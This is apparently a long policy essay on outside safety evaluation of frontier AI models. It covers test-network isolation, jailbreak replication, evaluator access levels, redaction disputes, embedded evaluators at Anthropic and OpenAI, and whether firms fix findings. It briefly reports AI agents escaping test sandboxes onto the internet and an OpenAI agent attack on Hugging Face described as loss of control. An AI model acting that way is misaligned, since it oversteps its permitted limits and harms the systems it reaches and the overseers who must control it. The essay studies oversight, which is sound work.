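The simplest precaution is to confirm that the test network is isolated before each series of runs and to watch its traffic during the runs. Anthropic admits that neither company did this carefully enough. It also thinks the models might have stayed offline if their instructions had listed which systems they were allowed to attack. But testers shouldn't rely on instructions alone, especially when the test is partly meant to show how a model behaves.

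Complete isolation may make a test less informative. Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular considers internet access necessary to fully test a model's cyber abilities. A tester could often get most of the benefit by copying the websites the test needs into the closed network or by allowing connections to a short list of real ones. If a test still needs the open internet, someone who can stop it immediately should be watching.

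Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Companies run so many tests that even failures this rare become likely, just as repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to succeed. A regulator who requests another thousand runs also asks the tester to take a small risk another thousand times.

Every additional team that repeats a jailbreak learns how to do it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator could leak what it learns or misuse an unprotected model. They recommend precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and limiting each person to the information their work requires. The people who repeat a jailbreak need the prompts, but the specialists who grade the answers don't. An official deciding on a temporary block may need only the result, the level of confidence and a contact for questions.

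Testers can also use less dangerous substitutes. Hong and his co-authors had participants work with a virus that scientists use as a laboratory tool, and the work still required many of the relevant skills. Their advisory board, which included biosecurity and national security experts, considered the risks of publishing before it approved the paper. In cybersecurity, testers can plant flaws in their own code, as Amazon did, but they may still need a riskier test to measure whether a model can find unknown flaws.

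### Data that would settle where the bar belongs

Nobody outside the companies seems to have the numbers to put into the formulas above. The most useful number is the share of reports that turn out to be serious, because one positive check is almost meaningless if that share is 1% but fairly convincing if it is 20%. Bounty programmes could publish how many jailbreak reports they received and how they finally graded them, without describing any technique.

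The error rates of the checks are also unknown. An organiser could measure them with planted weaknesses, as in the proposed trial of paid testers, by mixing reports known to be serious or harmless with the usual ones. If two teams reviewed each report, the organiser could also measure how often both made the same mistake.

To estimate the harm from waiting, regulators need to know how soon attackers use a jailbreak after a tester first finds it. Developers could search their usage logs from before and after each report for the same technique. The suspension of Fable 5 could help regulators estimate the harm from a false alarm. Companies that lost access between June 12 and July 1 could compare the number of flaws they repaired during those weeks with the number in the weeks before and after, although some would have switched to other models.

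Someone should repeat the biology trial with current models and many more people. If about 6.6% of the internet group finished, as before, the researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A cyber version would be cheaper. Researchers could give novices on an isolated network either a jailbroken model or the best freely available tools, and the difference in success between the two groups would directly measure the capability gain.

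If these studies showed that attackers usually take months to use a new jailbreak, governments could nearly always wait for an independent repeat before suspending a model. If attackers typically needed only days and novices gained a lot, a single good check might be enough to justify suspension.

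## Who controls access and what may be published

Outsiders can collect most of this evidence only if developers give them access to their systems and allow them to report what they find. Developers worry that testers will pass trade secrets to a rival or help attackers get around the safeguards. Evaluators answer that a company shouldn't edit a report on its own product. It is hard to address both concerns because the same information can be useful to customers, rivals and attackers. Customers need to know what share of dangerous requests a classifier misses, but a breakdown of that figure by subject would also show attackers where the classifier is weakest.

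### How access changes a test

Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, information about the model, and time. They combine these into three access levels, which they match to the EU Code of Practice's call for "appropriate" access. These levels describe what a tester gets, unlike the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

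| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, but with the option of switching off classifiers and using a version without safety training | The system prompt, topics left out of the training data, and a list of safeguards with their performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also further training on the tester's own data, the probabilities behind each word, and the classifiers' responses | Also the settings of the finished product and the methods of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
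| AL3 | Also the model's internal activations and the classifiers themselves | Also full internal test reports and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is enough to find obvious jailbreaks and to compare a model with and without its safeguards. AL2 makes the results more precise. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice virology question 30% of the time. A tester who asks it 100 times will usually get an estimate within about nine percentage points of that, while one who can see the model's probabilities can get the 30% figure from a single query. Seeing the probabilities helps less with long answers, because a model can phrase the same harmful instructions in many ways.

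Seeing the classifiers' responses lets a tester tell whether the model declined or a classifier blocked the answer. If the model would have helped, the classifier is the only thing protecting the public. A tester who can train the model further can remove its refusals and get closer to the limit of its abilities. At AL3, a tester can look inside the model for dangerous knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

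Time affects how much testers can do with the other access they are given. With three weeks or less, they mostly reuse existing tools and can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and the time was often much shorter. Seeing the model's probabilities can partly make up for a short test, since it reduces the number of tries needed. Extra documents can also help testers interpret results faster, but they help less when there is little time to read them.

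More access also gives a dishonest or careless tester more to leak. The probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and the classifiers' responses can help someone evade them. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions such as keeping the model on the developer's own servers can manage this risk, and they conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. They may be right, but they base this mainly on precautions used in other industries, not on a record of how often AI evaluators leak.

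In an August update, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The incidents seem to have done no harm, but they give a little evidence that the fear of attackers reaching a developer through its evaluator is reasonable. METR (2026) says it tests its defences at least once a year and takes advice from outside experts.

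### Approving the evidence or approving the text

Some agreements let the developer approve the whole report. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that evaluators could publish freely about a released model but needed its approval to publish results from pre-release red-teaming. METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.

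Other agreements let the developer decide only which confidential facts an evaluator may reveal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. METR says the companies had no editorial control over the rest.

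An evaluator can also check a company's redactions of its own reports, so that readers who can't see the missing passages know that someone outside the company has read them. While reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages that the public version leaves out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Earlier, in March, METR (2026) discussed the redactions in another Anthropic report after reading the full text.

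A company can influence what evaluators write even if it formally controls only the evidence and has no veto over the text. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine records of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face and redacted non-public information from their report. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. The evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

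Limited access also constrained that report. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, notes that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers warned that these agents had significantly worse judgement than people.

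### The September pledges and the October talks

On September 12, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day to do the same, with "employee-like access". OpenAI said later that month that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions for such embedded evaluators on September 18. Besides the limits on ownership and business ties, it asked for:

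- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to data about customers and other third parties
- candid one-to-one conversations with staff
- direct communication with the company's board
- full editorial control, with redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report

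More than 200 researchers have signed. However, the permitted grounds for redaction are broad. A company could describe almost any detail of its safeguards as intellectual property or a security matter, so what gets published depends largely on who decides whether a passage qualifies.

The two sides were far apart early in the negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were reportedly also considering having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from simultaneously working at another. By October 8, Anthropic's position had apparently begun to change.

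Anthropic said that this description wasn't accurate for all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators, which partly confirms the description. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information. That is hard to reconcile with METR's note from June, unless OpenAI had changed its practice since then.

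### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out the conflicting accounts:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR.
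- Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.
- Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work, she said, and hadn't been able to get the IT department to remove it.
- OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns.

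In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. METR declined to comment.

People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI suspected the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Both sides therefore connect at least part of the case to contact with evaluators, although Wang's case appears to have had little to do with them. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and whether OpenAI used the alleged sharing as a pretext. Outsiders can't settle that without seeing the messages and the policy.

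Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings to distance itself from METR, but it hasn't done so completely. On October 22, METR reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI chose METR as an embedded assessor.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, employees who aren't sure what counts as confidential will probably tell evaluators less. The Evaluator Forum's condition on retaliation protects evaluators, not the employees who talk to them. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would help, as would a written explanation whenever the company punishes someone for such a conversation.

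### Different terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company laptops and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the restrictions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees.

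On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo published the most detailed terms, which thezvi quotes at length. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports the limits on talking to staff.

| | Evaluator Forum's minimum | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
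|---|---|---|---|
| Staff contact | Candid one-to-one conversations | Staff can share information with METR much as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Internal records | Whatever comparable senior employees can see | Roughly what the risk assessment teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, but no internal Slack messages |
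| Redaction | For a limited time and on limited grounds | Narrowly defined categories; METR can question a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Right to publish | Full editorial control | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| Funding | Secure after a critical report, and never dependent on the findings | METR accepts no payment for this work but receives free tokens | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |

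METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out its funding terms. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic also expects its evaluators not to own Anthropic shares or take its money. Anthropic's choice of Faculty fits awkwardly with the purpose of that rule, because Faculty belongs to Accenture, Anthropic's commercial partner.

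METR's terms at Anthropic come close to the Forum's minimum, but Apollo's terms at OpenAI don't. Apollo can't publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to confirm harmless facts, because readers will suspect that a refusal hides something bad. But if OpenAI refused routinely, readers would learn little from any single refusal. Apollo could help readers interpret refusals by publishing how many confirmations it requested and how many it received.

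OpenAI's other assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce has six weeks to examine tests that OpenAI runs near the end of training, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

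Critics objected that this wasn't the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that a real employee can talk to colleagues and read Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right about the promise, but the agreements are still a step forward because Apollo has four months, far longer than evaluators usually got before, and Goodfire can examine parts of a model that outsiders rarely see.

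More access also creates more work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. But six people can investigate a few questions properly if they, rather than the company, choose them. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run.

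### What this means for misuse testing

Most of the embedded work examines how models behave on their own, such as whether they deceive their developers, rather than what people can make them do. This explains some of the demands for access. Evaluators looking for deception want training records because, as Apollo Research argues, tests of only the finished model may miss it. Misuse testers have less need for training records or Slack, and more need for a version of the model without safeguards, the classifiers' responses and enough time.

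Both kinds of tester face the same questions about publication, but so far misuse testers have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

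Someone needs to check a report about biological weapons for dangerous details. But Anthropic's stated reason for approving new evaluators' reports was that the evaluators were still learning how its models work. Neither reason requires Anthropic to control the conclusions. It could remove a dangerous laboratory detail and still let SecureBio say that the safeguards are inadequate.

The same division would work for jailbreaks. A public report could give the model version, the hours spent, the number of tries and the capability gain without including the prompts. Attackers would still learn from it that a weakness exists, so the evaluator could first give the developer a set period to fix it, as Project Zero does.

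### Whether companies act on findings

Publication would matter less if developers reliably fixed what evaluators found. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looks for public evidence that they do. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. It classifies 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

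Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. The study then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. It found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

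Companies probably respond to more than 14% of serious findings. The study counts a developer as not having responded if it quietly repaired a flaw or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. The sample also leaves out unpublished reports, including Amazon's on Fable 5, which led to a new classifier and a government order. The study is strong evidence that the public usually can't check whether a company fixed a problem, but weaker evidence that the company didn't fix it. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the paper on access levels and signed the Evaluator Forum's letter, so he already favoured stronger outside scrutiny.

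One proposal is to set formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs, as in other industries. For example, when the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it. AI developers could answer each serious finding in the same way, and the evaluator could then test the repair.

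Published findings may also become evidence in court. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is unclear whether the complaint relies on METR and Redwood's report about that attack. If prosecutors start using such reports, evaluators' work will have more effect, but developers will have another reason to restrict what evaluators see and write. Developers may stop granting access voluntarily if many such lawsuits follow, which is an argument for making access a legal duty.

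### Referees, confidential reports and limits on testers

A neutral referee could settle disputes over redactions. The developer would mark each passage it wanted to remove and name the permitted ground for removing it, and the referee would read the full text and decide within, say, two weeks. If a passage contained both a trade secret and an important fact about risk, the referee could replace it with a summary. METR can already complain publicly about Anthropic's redactions, but it can't reveal the redacted text, so readers, unlike a referee, can't judge who is right. The referee would need technical knowledge, tight security and no financial interest in any AI company, and few people have all of these.

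Alternatively, the evaluator could send the full report to a regulator in confidence and publish a redacted version. The regulator could then act on facts that the public can't safely see. METR has similarly suggested sharing more sensitive information only with government bodies or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR also acknowledged that disclosure duties might discourage developers from looking for risks.

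A confidential report does not build public trust if the regulator keeps its own work secret, as the US government has done with its testing framework. The developer should get the report at the same time as the regulator so that it can reply. The Evaluator Forum's proposal for direct communication with the company's board would add another reader who could act on a finding, although the board has a duty to the company.

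A ban on evaluators moving between rival companies deals with leaks more directly. It could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a ban on whole organisations would force it to choose one. It could then no longer compare the two companies' practices, and it would depend more heavily on the one it chose. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could assign different people to each company and forbid them from sharing what they learned. This would sacrifice some expertise in a small field, but that seems reasonable in exchange for deeper access.

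None of these measures replaces the others. The bar on individuals addresses the fear of rivals, but it doesn't stop a company from removing an embarrassing paragraph. The referee prevents that, and the confidential report limits the damage if the referee makes a wrong decision. A government starting with only one measure should probably choose the referee, because evaluators and developers have clashed most directly over control of the text.

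### Measuring the cost of redactions

Some of this dispute is about facts that nobody has measured. A developer could test whether redactions hide anything important by giving one group of specialists the full versions of several reports and another group the public versions. Both groups would estimate how likely a novice was to get dangerous help from the model and say whether they would release it. Similar answers would give evaluators less reason to complain, but if the group with the full reports was consistently more worried, the redactions would be removing information that the public needs.

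A trial with planted weaknesses, like the one proposed for paid testers, could show whether deeper access is worth the risk. Some teams would test the safeguards at AL1 and others at AL2. If the AL2 teams found many more weaknesses, developers would struggle to justify limiting testers to AL1 for their most capable models.

Developers could also publish the number of leaks traced to evaluators and to their own employees, per person with access. They already trust large numbers of employees with these secrets, and many of those employees later join competitors. If embedded evaluators leaked no more often than employees, fear of leaks would justify applying the same precautions to both, but not giving developers the right to approve an evaluator's conclusions.
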